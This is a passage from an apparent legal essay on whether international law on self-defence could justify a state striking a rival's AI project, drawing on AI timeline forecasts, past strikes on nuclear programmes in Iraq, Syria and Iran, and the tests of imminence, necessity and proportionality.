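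A's case seems stronger on the last-window reading, because A would lose its opportunity in April, but it still fails Schmitt's test by a wide margin. A also has to show that an attack is almost certain, and the 30 per cent is only the chance that B acquires the capability. If A thinks it as likely as not that B would then use it, the chance of an attack is 15 per cent, and even if B were sure to use it, the chance would be only 30 per cent. Under Bethlehem's factors, A could point to the scale of the harm and the lack of a later opportunity. But B has no record of attacks on A, and A could hardly have a reasonable basis for calling an attack imminent when its own analysts thought it unlikely.

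Only preventive self-defence gives A a right to act in time, and it does so very early. The 2002 American strategy set no minimum probability, so A could argue for blowing up the cooling plant in January. If A took Rice's caution seriously, it would first spend the three months until April on diplomacy. B could apply the same doctrine to A's agents and training runs.

A's claim of imminence is weaker in the reckless case, because the 30 per cent would be the chance that a civilian system escapes, and nobody in B has committed to an attack or is considering one. In the private-developer case, A would have the same difficulty with the company and would still have to justify using force on B's territory.

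### Extending the last window to AI

A's argument would be strongest on different facts. Suppose its spies have a signed order from B's government to use the new system against A's nuclear command network as soon as training ends. An earlier model has defeated copies of that network in tests, and B's engineers expect the new one to do so more reliably. In April, B will begin copying the weights to several hidden sites. A could then argue that the danger is grave, that B is committed to attacking, and that its own chance to act will end in April, after which it will be unable to defend itself.

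Gravity is the easiest of these premises to establish, since the loss of a nuclear deterrent could leave a country at its enemy's mercy. A sceptic can answer that the severity of a possible attack doesn't show whether one is coming. Lubell also points out that writers who defend anticipatory self-defence usually have a devastating attack in mind. Extreme harm may therefore be a minimum condition for acting early, rather than a reason to relax the other conditions.

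A would reply that it meets the minimum, and it could cite Emer de Vattel, the eighteenth-century Swiss jurist, who wrote that a state may forestall a danger in proportion to both its probability and its seriousness. But if A multiplies the two, almost any large project by a rival will qualify. For example, a 1 per cent chance of an attack that kills ten million people amounts to 100,000 expected deaths, far more than a raid would cause. Schmitt quotes Vattel with approval but still requires an attack that is almost certain. A state still needs proof of the danger when the possible harm is grave, though somewhat weaker proof may be enough.

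B would reply that it is not committed, because its leaders can withdraw the order. Writing about private plots in 1625, Hugo Grotius held that even when a man has prepared an ambush or is laying poison, his intended victim may not kill him unless it is quite certain that nothing else will avert the danger. A would answer that any order, including one to launch missiles, can be withdrawn until someone carries it out, so revocability alone cannot be decisive. On the facts supposed here, A has the stronger argument. Without the signed order, though, B has committed itself only to a training run, and states have many reasons to train a model. A's argument would fail at this point in most real cases.

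In the reckless case, A might argue that no decision to attack is needed, because a process that leads to disaster on its own is equivalent to a commitment to attack. This would make the test depend on danger rather than aggression. It also overstates how inevitable the disaster is, because B can halt the run while it is still under B's control, and A can offer B evidence and help.

Whether the window is closing depends on A's own estimate of what its agents can do, and a closed window can reopen. B will still need chips, electricity and engineers after April, and A may find another way in. Schmitt's rule that weak states may act sooner also creates an awkward incentive, since a government that neglected its network security would gain a right to strike earlier than one that had paid for good defences. A can reply that copying the weights is a physical event that happens on a particular date,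 after which no single raid can remove the model. This is a fair reply if A has good evidence of the date.

Lubell asks what a state must be trying to prevent when it acts in its last window of opportunity: the acquisition of a weapon, an attack already in preparation, or only the loss of its own chance to bomb the weapon. State A cannot justify bombing state B's data centre only by showing that it will soon lose the chance. If A has B's signed order for an attack, it can argue that destroying the data centre is also the way to stop that particular attack.

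The last premise is that A will lose the power to defend itself if it waits. After April, A could still disconnect its command network from others, disperse its forces, and warn B that its submarines would retaliate. It could also ask the Security Council to act, though B may hold a veto. A would answer that these measures may not work against a system more capable than the people who designed the measures. The natural comparison is with Allhoff's prisoner, and if A's position were like his, an imminence rule would be hard to justify.

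The prisoner, however, knows what his captor intends and that no help is coming. Lubell doubts that a government can know such things about an attack far in the future, because too much can change in the meantime. For the same reason, he thinks a claim of necessity becomes less credible the further off the attack is. A's raid might also achieve less than the prisoner's escape. If B restarted the run from a saved copy, A would face another last window within months, and on this argument it could strike again each time B rebuilt.

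On the improved facts, a follower of Schmitt might accept A's argument if A could prove the contents of the order and that the system would probably work. A government that accepts only anticipatory self-defence in Lord Goldsmith's sense would still say that A had acted months too early.

### Forecasts as evidence

Article 51 sets no standard of proof. Lawyers often ask for "clear and convincing" evidence, which is more than a balance of probabilities and less than proof beyond reasonable doubt. But Schmitt argues that a state must be certain beyond reasonable doubt that diplomacy, sanctions or the Security Council would fail. In 2005 the ICJ looked closely at Uganda's evidence and rejected unsupported internal political reports, unreliable news stories and unsigned witness statements. After the 2008 war between Russia and Georgia, an independent fact-finding mission found too little evidence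 that an attack by Russian troops near the border had been imminent, although the troops may have posed an abstract danger.

Most of that evidence concerned things that had already happened. A claim of imminence also contains a prediction, and Lubell insists that no prediction of an attack is ever certain, so the law can only require a government to be certain enough. His example is a state that would act at 95 per cent certainty against an ordinary attack and at 80 per cent against one with weapons of mass destruction. If its estimates were accurate, one in five of the raids it launched at 80 per cent would hit a country that was not going to attack. At the 15 per cent in the January example, it would be seventeen in twenty. A higher threshold reduces these mistakes, but more attacks then go ahead that the victim could have stopped.

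Even careful people can mistake such estimates for facts. Schmitt declined to judge whether attacking Iraq would be lawful because he had not reviewed its weapons programmes in depth, yet later in the same article he wrote, without qualification, that Saddam Hussein had continued to develop weapons of mass destruction in secret. After the invasion, American inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme.

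AI forecasts are less settled than that intelligence seemed. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters known for the scenario *AI 2027*, revises its predictions every few months. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines had become only slightly shorter.

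Less than three months later the group revised its forecasts sharply. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration came from AI itself. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had put the chance of so large an effect by November below 4 per cent. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually everything before 2028 at between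 35 and 65 per cent.

The new forecast may well be more accurate than the old one. The forecasters warn that their modelling may contain errors but think these are very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions. Their methods give median dates for the superhuman researcher from February 2027 to mid-2028. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the field closely, agrees that timelines should shorten. But in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below half and warns that small changes in an exponential growth rate can greatly shift the predicted date.

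If A had adopted a rule allowing it to strike once such a system became more likely than not within fourteen months, the rule would have permitted a strike in November but not in August by the AI Futures Project's figures, and in neither month by Mowshowitz's. By the first set of figures, A would have gained a right to bomb B because analysts had new information about the pace of work at an American company, even if B had not changed what it was doing. A government that wanted to strike could also choose the forecaster whose figures allowed it.

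The forecasts, too, concern capability: Lifland and colleagues predict when some developer will have a certain kind of AI, not whether any government will use it to attack A. Their prediction is also conditional on there being no deliberate slowdown, and they call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. A state that relied on their numbers to justify a raid would have to explain why it had not pursued the remedy they recommend.

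A forecast could supply part of the proof that an attack was imminent, but it cannot show that B has decided to attack. Suppose B had finished its system, chosen its targets and ordered their destruction for Tuesday. A would still need an expert estimate of whether the system would work, which is a narrow technical question, and A could test the answer against results from B's laboratory. To meet a clear and convincing standard, A should have to show that the answer holds across the differing estimates of competent experts, and not only on the most alarming one.

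In the reckless case there is no such decision, so a state would have to rely almost entirely on the forecast. If the catastrophe would be the first of its kind, there is no record of similar events against which to check the forecasters' accuracy. The ICJ has said that a distant peril can count as imminent if its arrival is certain and inevitable, but that was in an environmental dispute about the separate plea of necessity. A forecast of 30 per cent would not meet that test either.

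In *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity*, Grimal and Pollard base a legal argument on the hope that better forecasting could solve the problem. They would let an advanced AI, acting as the defending state's decision-maker, authorise force against a grave threat that is not yet imminent, though they accept that present law generally forbids this. Their proposal does not depend on the enemy having AI, and it gives state A no special right to attack a data centre.

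Grimal and Pollard's main proposal is to change the date at which the law tests necessity. If an attack may come in 2029, it is very hard for a state to call force a last resort in 2021, because it still has eight years to try something else. They would have the AI calculate how events will unfold and apply the test as of 2029, when the alternatives will have run out. If it found that acting early would cause less harm, it could act early. It would also have to take account of conditions after the war. They compare it to a chess engine, which considers the opening, the middle game and the endgame together and may choose moves that no human player understands. Much of what they have in mind is propaganda meant to weaken an adversary over many years, rather than bombing.

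A weakness of the proposal is that war is harder to predict than chess. Chess players see the whole board and play by fixed rules, whereas governments conceal their plans, change leaders and respond to what others do, including to the news that a rival's machine has predicted war with them. Grimal and Pollard cite an American general who said in 2021 that AI was helping planners to look days ahead, and a prediction eight years ahead is a much larger claim. The defending state would also be asking others to accept a calculation that its own officials could not follow, which makes Evans's complaint about a sole judge harder to answer.

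## What strikes on nuclear programmes show

Israel and the United States have bombed nuclear programmes because they feared what a hostile government would do with a weapon it did not yet have. These raids are the closest precedents for striking an AI project. Other governments' reactions to them are the best evidence of how far customary law allows force against a danger that is still developing.

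### Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France was building for Iraq near Baghdad. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. Iraq was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency had found no breach by Iraq.

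Israel told the Security Council that it had acted in self-defence because Iraq meant to build nuclear bombs to use against it. It said it had to strike before Iraq's reactor started up, since bombing a working reactor could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. A state planning to bomb a data centre before anyone can copy a model's weights would similarly be arguing that it had limited time to act.

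The Council rejected Israel's case within two weeks. The first paragraph of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 487* (1981) strongly condemns "the military attack by Israel in clear violation of the Charter". The Security Council's voting record shows that all fifteen members, including the United States, voted for it. The Council also told Israel to refrain from any such attacks or threats in future and said Iraq was entitled to redress, but it imposed no sanctions.

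The American reasons for that vote can be read in more than one way. According to Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum "Operation Epic Fury and International Law"*, the United States held that "the military capacity to injure or even to destroy another State" is not a sufficient basis for defensive force. On that view, the destructive potential of a finished AI system would not by itself justify a strike on the project developing it. But Jeane Kirkpatrick, the American ambassador, told the Council that her government's judgement rested solely on Israel's failure to exhaust peaceful means. On her reasoning, a state that had exhausted those means might have had a case for striking.

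### The Syrian reactor, 2007

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building near Deir ez-Zor in eastern Syria. American officials said the following April that it had housed an almost finished reactor, built with North Korean help and suited to making plutonium for weapons. Syria called it an ordinary military building and quickly cleared the site. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building had very probably been a reactor, which Syria should have declared. The agency's board referred the matter to the Security Council, which took no action. Syria is not known to have rebuilt the reactor.

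Israel offered no legal justification and did not acknowledge the raid until 2018. Hardly any government protested, and the Council adopted nothing. But Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, complained that Israel had bombed the site before inspectors could examine it.

### Iran, 2025 and 2026

Iran's programme was much larger and more advanced. As Galbraith (2025) recounts in *United States Bombs Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, American intelligence reports in early 2025 suggested that Iran could turn its enriched uranium into weapon-usable material within days. The reports also concluded that Iran was at least a year from fitting a nuclear warhead to a ballistic missile and had not finally decided to build a nuclear weapon. On 12 June the IAEA's board found that Iran had repeatedly failed since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and activities.

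Israel attacked the next day, hitting nuclear plants, military bases, commanders and scientists. On 22 June the United States bombed the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and fired missiles at the nuclear complex at Isfahan. Galbraith cites one estimate that more than 1,000 people died in Iran, over 400 of them civilians.

Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, set out his government's case in a letter attached to Danon and Sa'ar's *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (2025). He described Iran's nuclear and missile programmes as an "existential and imminent threat" and the operation as "the last window of opportunity to prevent Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons". He also cited the hundreds of missiles Iran had fired at Israel in 2024 and its support for armed groups. He did not mention Article 51, as critics writing for Just Security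 noted.

In the US Mission to the UN's *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i.* (2025), the American government claimed collective self-defence of Israel and said its objective was to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium. It argued that, given Iran's record, nobody could safely assume that Iran would not use a nuclear weapon.

At the Security Council's emergency meeting on 22 June, only Israel clearly supported the American strike. Algeria, China, Iraq, Pakistan, Russia and Sierra Leone doubted or denied that it was lawful. Iran later cited Resolution 487 in its complaint to the UN, according to The New Region's *Iran urges UN to ‘condemn’ Israeli, US attacks on nuclear sites* (2025), but the Council did not condemn any state.

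The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, while Oman was mediating talks between Washington and Tehran. This was a general war rather than a raid on a nuclear programme. *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force* (D'Alessandra, 2026) records that the opening attack killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. American aims included destroying Iran's missiles, missile factories and navy. Nuclear facilities also came under attack (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026).

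The US Mission to the UN's *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026) justified the operation as the latest stage of a conflict already under way. It again claimed collective self-defence of Israel, and said that Iran was expanding its missile forces to shield the rebuilding of its nuclear programme. The IDF's *The Legality of Operation Roaring Lion* (2026) made the same argument about an existing conflict, denying that Israel had started a new war.

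Reactions were more divided than in 1981. When the Council met on the first day, China and Russia criticised the attack and Pakistan called it unwarranted, according to the United Nations' *Iran Strikes Could Trigger Wider Conflict in Middle East, Secretary-General Warns*. Colombia warned against "selective interpretations" of self-defence. Britain, France and Germany stressed that they had not taken part and avoided the question of legality. Canada and Australia said they supported US action to stop Iran from obtaining a nuclear weapon.

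On 11 March the Security Council adopted a resolution on Iran's retaliation against seven Arab states. The United Nations' *Security Council Adopts Resolution on Iran and Gulf States* (2026) gives the vote as thirteen to none, with China and Russia abstaining. AFP's *UN Security Council demands Iran halt attacks on Gulf states* (2026) reports that the text did not mention the American and Israeli strikes, and that this omission angered China and Russia.

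### An existing war or a preventive strike

The governments that attacked Iran made two legal claims, which they often combined in their letters: that they were already in an armed conflict with Iran, and that they had to prevent it from obtaining a nuclear bomb. If state A has never exchanged fire with state B, it can use only the second of these claims to justify bombing B's data centre.

The US State Department's Legal Adviser gave the fullest account of the existing-conflict claim in *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026). He argued that Iran and militias it supported had attacked American forces for years, that Iran had attacked Israel directly in 2024, and that these attacks had begun armed conflicts. In his view, the ceasefire of June 2025 only paused those conflicts, because all sides kept preparing to fight. He reasoned that while a conflict continues, a state need not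 show again that an attack is imminent or that force is necessary and proportionate. JUSTICE, a legal journal, reports that Israel takes a similar position. Some lawyers writing for Just Security in 2025 also thought an ongoing conflict gave Israel a sounder basis than anticipatory or preventive self-defence.

Just Security objects that the claim confuses the law on how states fight with the law on whether they may start fighting. Under the Geneva Conventions, an armed conflict can begin with the capture of a single soldier, because those rules are meant to protect people as soon as fighting starts. It would be odd if such a low threshold also freed a government from the limits on going to war. Russia and Ukraine had been in an armed conflict since 2014, but that did not make Russia's 2022 invasion lawful.

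The Legal Adviser relied on a 2016 speech by Brian Egan, one of his predecessors. Egan had said only that a state lawfully fighting an armed group need not establish imminence again before each action. He did not dispense with necessity or proportionality. The Legal Adviser's argument also had a factual problem, because President Trump had announced in June 2025 that the war had reached its "Official END". Galbraith adds that, even if a conflict existed, the months between Iran's last direct attack on Israel in 2024 and the Israeli operation of June 2025 raise doubts about whether the operation was necessary.

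The claim, if it is sound, depends on missile and militia attacks that had already happened. Two states at peace that are competing over AI have no comparable attacks between them. If A and B were already at war for some other reason, A would no longer need to argue that AI is dangerous to justify fighting, but would only need a reason to treat the data centre as a lawful target.

The preventive claim would transfer easily to AI. Sa'ar described the last window as a chance to stop Iran from acquiring a weapon, whereas Schmitt's version of the last-window test requires an aggressor irrevocably committed to attack. In a footnote to its statement, the State Department, like Sa'ar, argues that the last effective opportunity to defend a population from nuclear attack may come before a hostile government "obtains a nuclear weapon and the ability to attack with it". A could make most of its case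 by replacing "a nuclear weapon" with "superintelligence". Yet in the same statement, the State Department says that the United States "does not rely on a theory of imminence" to justify the war.

Independent lawyers disagreed about whether the preventive strikes on Iran could be justified as self-defence. The Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Legality of Israel's Action Against Iran Under International Law* defends the 2025 operation as a response to an imminent attack. In defence of the 2026 strikes, Rosa Freedman, a law professor at the University of Reading, told the German broadcaster DW that the law must be read in light of Iran's threats over decades. But Rebecca Hamilton, in Just Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (2026), called the American attack a textbook violation of the Charter.

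In 2025 the critics had the stronger case on imminence. Iran had threatened and previously attacked Israel, which is more than A could show in most AI rivalries. But American intelligence, cited by Galbraith, estimated that Iran was at least a year away from a missile warhead and found no decision to build one. An attack is not imminent if nobody has decided to make the weapon, on any reading that still requires a commitment to attack.

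### Practice, protest and silence

How much a raid can contribute to a new customary rule depends partly on the attacker's legal argument. The ICJ explained in the Nicaragua case that when a state breaks a rule but justifies its conduct by an exception within that rule, it tends to confirm the rule. A state that claims a new exception may help to change the law, but only if other states share the claim in principle. D'Alessandra notes that the ban on aggression is also a peremptory norm, one of the few rules that states cannot set aside by agreement. A handful of supportive statements would not be enough to change it.

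In 2018 the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body on the development of international law, concluded that when states fail to react to a practice over time, this may be evidence that they accept it as law. This applies only if the states were in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction.

The Syrian raid meets these conditions poorly. Israel claimed no legal right to strike, and Syria denied that there had been a reactor, so other governments had no legal argument to accept. They may simply have been relieved that the reactor was gone.

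The reactions of 2026 are harder to interpret. Britain, France and Germany knew what had happened and chose their words carefully. Hamilton thinks they knew the attack was unlawful but held back because they depended on the United States and Trump was ready to punish critics with tariffs and worse. If she is right, their restraint is poor evidence of what they believed the law to be. Canada and Australia went further by endorsing an aim, but neither said that international law permits force to achieve it.

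The whole record can be read as showing that the law is becoming more permissive. The Council unanimously condemned the 1981 raid, almost nobody objected to the 2007 raid, and by 2026 several Western governments either approved of the attack or declined to judge it, while the Council condemned only the retaliation. A lawyer for A could say that governments increasingly tolerate force against weapons programmes they regard as sufficiently dangerous, and that they now uphold the old rule mainly in speeches.

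The strikes can also be read the opposite way, as evidence that governments doubt the law allows preventive strikes, since they would otherwise have had little need for other arguments. Israel said nothing in 2007. In 2025 it called the threat imminent and cited Iran's earlier attacks, and in 2026 Israel and the United States relied mainly on a war already in progress. Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* argues that the United States has never adopted preventive self-defence as its legal position, and that even in 2003 it justified invading Iraq by Iraq's breach of a ceasefire resolution. Several states also protested in both 2025 and 2026, and the Security Council's failure to condemn the strikes is weak evidence that other states accepted them, because the United States can veto a condemnation.

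The restrictive reading is the better account of the law, because states have not generally accepted a right to strike a programme before an attack is imminent. Even so, a powerful government can expect consequences closer to those the permissive reading implies. An American or Chinese leader who bombed an AI project could expect a divided response and no penalty from the Security Council, though a weaker state could not count on the same treatment.

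### Whether the strikes worked

The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps compiled cases from 1941 to 2000 in which states attacked another country's nuclear programme or seriously considered doing so. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), they used statistical models to identify three factors in particular that made this more likely: earlier violent conflict between the two countries, a highly autocratic government in the target state, and sharply different foreign-policy interests.

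Their study explains when states attack nuclear programmes. It does not measure how long an attack delays a bomb, but it does show why that delay is hard to measure. States attack the programmes that frighten them most, so a simple comparison of bombed and unbombed programmes would partly reflect differences that existed before the attacks. The alternative is to work out what a particular government would probably have done without the raid.

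Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which draws on Iraqi sources that became available after 2003, concludes that before Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor, Iraq was drifting towards a nuclear option without a dedicated weapons programme. The reactor was also poorly suited to producing plutonium for bombs, and French technicians and IAEA inspectors would have been monitoring it. After the raid, Saddam Hussein set up a secret programme to enrich uranium. This route was slower and more difficult, so the raid set Iraq back technically, but it also gave the effort political commitment and resources that it had lacked. By commonly cited figures, the staff grew from about 400 to about 7,000. A decade later, despite much waste, Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon.

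Her counterfactual is open to dispute, since Saddam might have ordered a weapons programme anyway, perhaps during his war with Iran, and he would then have had a reactor and more trained staff. But Iraq's progress after 1981 makes it hard to cite Osirak as proof that one raid can end a nuclear programme.

In the 1991 Gulf War, weeks of coalition bombing missed much of Iraq's nuclear programme because the planners did not know it was there. According to the US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), the coalition's target list on the eve of the war contained two nuclear sites. UN inspectors later found more than twenty and dismantled the programme.

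Syria is the case that most favours the attackers. The reactor was a single building, and the country relied on North Korea to build it. Israel's silence may also have made it easier for Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, to avoid retaliating. A frontier AI project in a large country would have few of these vulnerabilities, because it would have its own engineers, several data centres and a model that its developers could copy.

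Estimates of the damage to Iran's nuclear programme differed from the start. Trump said in June 2025 that the strikes had "completely and totally obliterated" the key enrichment facilities. An early American intelligence assessment reported in the press put the delay at only a few months, and in July the Pentagon put it at one to two years. Just over eight months after the June strikes, the United States went to war with Iran again, citing Iran's efforts to rebuild the programme. But shortly before that war, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said Iran was not enriching uranium, so the June strikes had evidently interrupted enrichment.

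The physical damage from the 2025 strikes on Iran is not in much doubt, but the IAEA cannot now establish how much of Iran's enriched uranium is left or where it is. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to have been operating. *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the agency's last estimate of the stockpile, from the day the bombing began, as 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent. By the agency's yardstick, that is enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

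The IAEA also lost track of a fourth plant. Iran declared a new enrichment facility at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing started that morning. Seventeen months later the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Western governments accuse Iran of stonewalling. Iran's ambassador to the agency replied that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring reverses cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), by the state broadcaster Press TV.

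Without inspections, nobody outside Iran can reliably say how long the delay will be. Rebuilding large plants would take years if Iran had to start from nothing, but a small hidden plant supplied with highly enriched uranium could produce bomb material much sooner. The strikes gained the attackers time but left them less able to tell how much. A raid on an AI project could have the same result if B moved its surviving chips and saved models to places that A had never identified. Even a short delay might be worth having if A used it to negotiate a halt, but bombing would also give B a reason to hurry.

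### How far the nuclear analogy reaches

Nuclear programmes are subject to treaty rules that have no counterpart for AI. Iraq, Syria and Iran had all joined the NPT and accepted inspection, so other states could point to specific duties and to an agency able to judge whether they had met them. Breaching those duties does not make a strike lawful. When the IAEA finds that a state has failed to comply, it reports the matter to the Security Council, and critics of the 2025 operation stress that the agency described Iran's failures as a question for the Council. With AI, if B trains a model that A considers intolerable, B has probably not broken any commitment, and A has no inspectors to send or board to ask for a finding.

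Uranium is also easier to interpret than computing power. Most power reactors run on fuel enriched to about 5 per cent, so a large stock at 60 per cent invites suspicion, and the United States relied on that difference in its letter of June 2025. Nobody has found an equivalent threshold for AI, and one training run can serve both civilian and military purposes. Resolution 487 recognised Iraq's right to develop nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, even though Israel suspected a weapons programme. B could claim the same right for AI, and would have more evidence of ordinary use to support it.

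The precedents fit the rival case best, since each raid responded to a fear that a hostile government would use a weapon. None concerned a state whose experiment might go wrong, or a private company its government could not control. In the reckless case, A could argue that the analogy understates the danger, because a stored bomb, unlike an escaping AI, does nothing until someone decides to use it. A could add that, without inspectors, it has fewer peaceful ways to find out what B is doing.

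Those are reasons to create a treaty with inspections, as the 2025 draft agreement proposes. A new exception to the ban on force would still need other states to accept it.

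## Necessity, proportionality and lawful targets

Suppose A can overcome the objections so far, because B has begun an armed attack or is about to. A's force must still be necessary and proportionate, and A may aim it only at lawful targets.

### Necessity

Force in self-defence is necessary if no adequate peaceful means would stop the attack and force can stop it. Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, takes the first condition from Roberto Ago, an Italian jurist who reported to the International Law Commission on state responsibility. Ago wrote that a state has no justification for using force if it could have achieved the same result without it. The second condition follows from the purpose of self-defence, since a raid that cannot stop an attack is not needed to stop it.

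According to Roscini, A can meet the necessity requirement without first trying every alternative, if it has reasonable grounds to expect that the alternatives would fail. He mentions negotiation, economic sanctions, police operations and, against a cyberattack, cyber defences. Once an attack is under way, lawyers presume that such measures are inadequate. Before an attack starts, necessity depends heavily on how much time is left. If B's system will not be ready for three months, A can use that time to cut off B's supply of chips, isolate its own nuclear command network or offer B a mutual halt.

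In the rival case, A could meet this requirement fairly easily if B were about to attack, because an export ban does nothing against a finished system. The reckless case is harder for A because B does not want a disaster either, so good evidence and an offer of technical help might persuade it to stop. Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg (2021), in *Resorting to the Use of Force in Nuclear Operations*, think that force is unlikely to be necessary in response to a nuclear event that was plainly unintended. An escaped AI that kept doing damage would differ from a single accident, but A would still have to show that bombing B would stop the AI and that B could not or would not stop it. In the private-developer case, the obvious alternative to force is B's own police, and Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg say that A must normally demand action from B and allow time for it.

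### Whether a strike would work

Suppose B can launch its attack from any one of ten data centres, and A has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each. If the outcomes are independent, A has about a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰) of destroying all ten, so it would probably leave B able to attack. To raise that chance to 90 per cent, A would need about a 99 per cent chance of destroying each data centre, which it might reach by sending two independent raids against each.

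The outcomes may not be independent. If every strike depended on blinding B's radar, the chance of destroying all ten sites could be as high as 90 per cent, but a failure would leave all ten standing. If B needs at least two sites, A succeeds as long as no more than one survives, and the chance of that is about 74 per cent if the outcomes are independent. All these figures assume that A knows about every site, but the coalition that bombed Iraq in 1991 did not know about all of Iraq's.

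If B has hidden three copies of the model's weights, and A has an even chance of finding and destroying each, the chance of eliminating all three copies and all ten data centres falls to a little over 4 per cent. Even so, destroying the data centres would delay B until it rebuilt or rented others.

Ukraine's attacks on Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, give some idea of how long such a delay might last. In October 2026 Ukrainian drones struck three of the company's six large data centres. *Data centre warfare* (2026), a Digital Economic Security Lab paper by researchers at Aalto University in Finland, says the sites housed three of Yandex's AI supercomputers. Yandex moved some of its work to other Russian cloud companies. The newspaper *Kommersant* estimated that replacing the damaged equipment would take about six months, at a time of record hardware prices, and some capacity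 may never return.

An attack on a data centre can destroy data permanently. Six months after Iranian drones damaged Amazon's data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, the company told customers that it could not restore some data stored in the United Arab Emirates. But a developer that expected an attack would be unlikely to keep its most valuable model in only one building.

Whether a six-month delay is enough depends on what A is defending itself against. If B has ordered its system to attack next week, and A can use the delay to repair the weaknesses the system would exploit, the raid has stopped that attack. If A's complaint is only that B is getting stronger, A will face the same situation once B has rebuilt. Roscini follows Ago in limiting self-defence to repelling an attack, which excludes punishment and general deterrence. A series of raids to keep B permanently short of computing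 power would be hard to justify under that limit.

### How much force the defence requires

Proportionality in self-defence means using no more force than the defence requires. Some lawyers instead compare the response with the attack that provoked it, and the ICJ's *Oil Platforms* judgment gives them some support. After a mine badly damaged one of its warships but killed no one, the United States launched an operation that destroyed two Iranian frigates and several other vessels and aircraft. The Court held that this was disproportionate.

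Most scholars, including Roscini, prefer to measure force against its defensive purpose rather than the size of the attack. Otherwise a state might have to accept defeat because the only effective defence was larger than the attack. Size is still useful evidence, since a response far larger than the attack suggests that the defender had some other aim. Courts have also looked at where the defender fought and for how long. In 2005 the ICJ objected that Uganda had responded to cross-border raids by seizing towns and airports hundreds of kilometres from its border.

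If destroying the cooling plant would stop B's attack, A may not also destroy B's chip factories and national grid. If the attacker is a private company, Roscini's account of attacks by non-state groups implies that A must direct its force at the company and spare B's own infrastructure, unless the company also uses it. A must also stop using force once it has neutralised the attack. With AI, A may never know whether it has done so, because someone could still have a copy of the weights on a drive. If that uncertainty alone justified more bombing, A could continue to use force indefinitely.

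### Whether survival justifies any force

A government that fears extinction may think these limits far too strict, and it can point to the ICJ's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. The court found that the threat or use of such weapons would generally violate the law of armed conflict. But it could not conclude definitively whether it would be lawful or unlawful in "an extreme circumstance of self-defence" in which a state's very survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this part of the opinion, and the President's casting vote carried it.

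A could argue that if survival might excuse using a nuclear weapon, it must excuse a conventional raid on ten buildings. The argument carries some weight when lawyers measure proportionality against the defensive purpose, because a state facing destruction may need much force to prevent it. Roscini cites the passage as a sign that the Court took this approach and would not rule out even the most destructive weapons when survival was at stake.

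The passage supports less than A needs. The judges said they could not decide, and their failure to find a prohibition is not permission. They did not define survival, which could mean the physical existence of a people, the state's independence or merely the continuation of its government. The definition would matter if China's leaders feared that American superintelligence would bring down the Communist Party without killing anyone. The Court also did not settle whether a state could rely on the passage to defend an ally.

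The Court was also discussing self-defence, so it assumed that an armed attack had already triggered that right. It did not say that a threat to survival could substitute for an attack. In the same opinion, all the judges agreed that any use of nuclear weapons must be compatible with humanitarian law. Lawyers have argued ever since about how that fits with the Court's doubt about extreme cases.

A might try to avoid the puzzle by multiplying harm by probability again, this time to decide how much force it may use. Suppose a catastrophe would kill *L* people and has a probability *p*, and a strike would remove a fraction *r* of that probability while killing *H* people. A could call the strike proportionate whenever

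*p* × *r* × *L* > *H*.

If eight billion lives are at stake, the probability of catastrophe is one in 100,000 and a strike would halve it, the left side comes to 40,000. The formula would then allow A to kill almost 40,000 people to reduce a danger that would almost certainly never materialise. If A also counted all the people who would never be born, *L* would have no obvious ceiling, and the formula would place no limit on force, because someone can always imagine a larger catastrophe.

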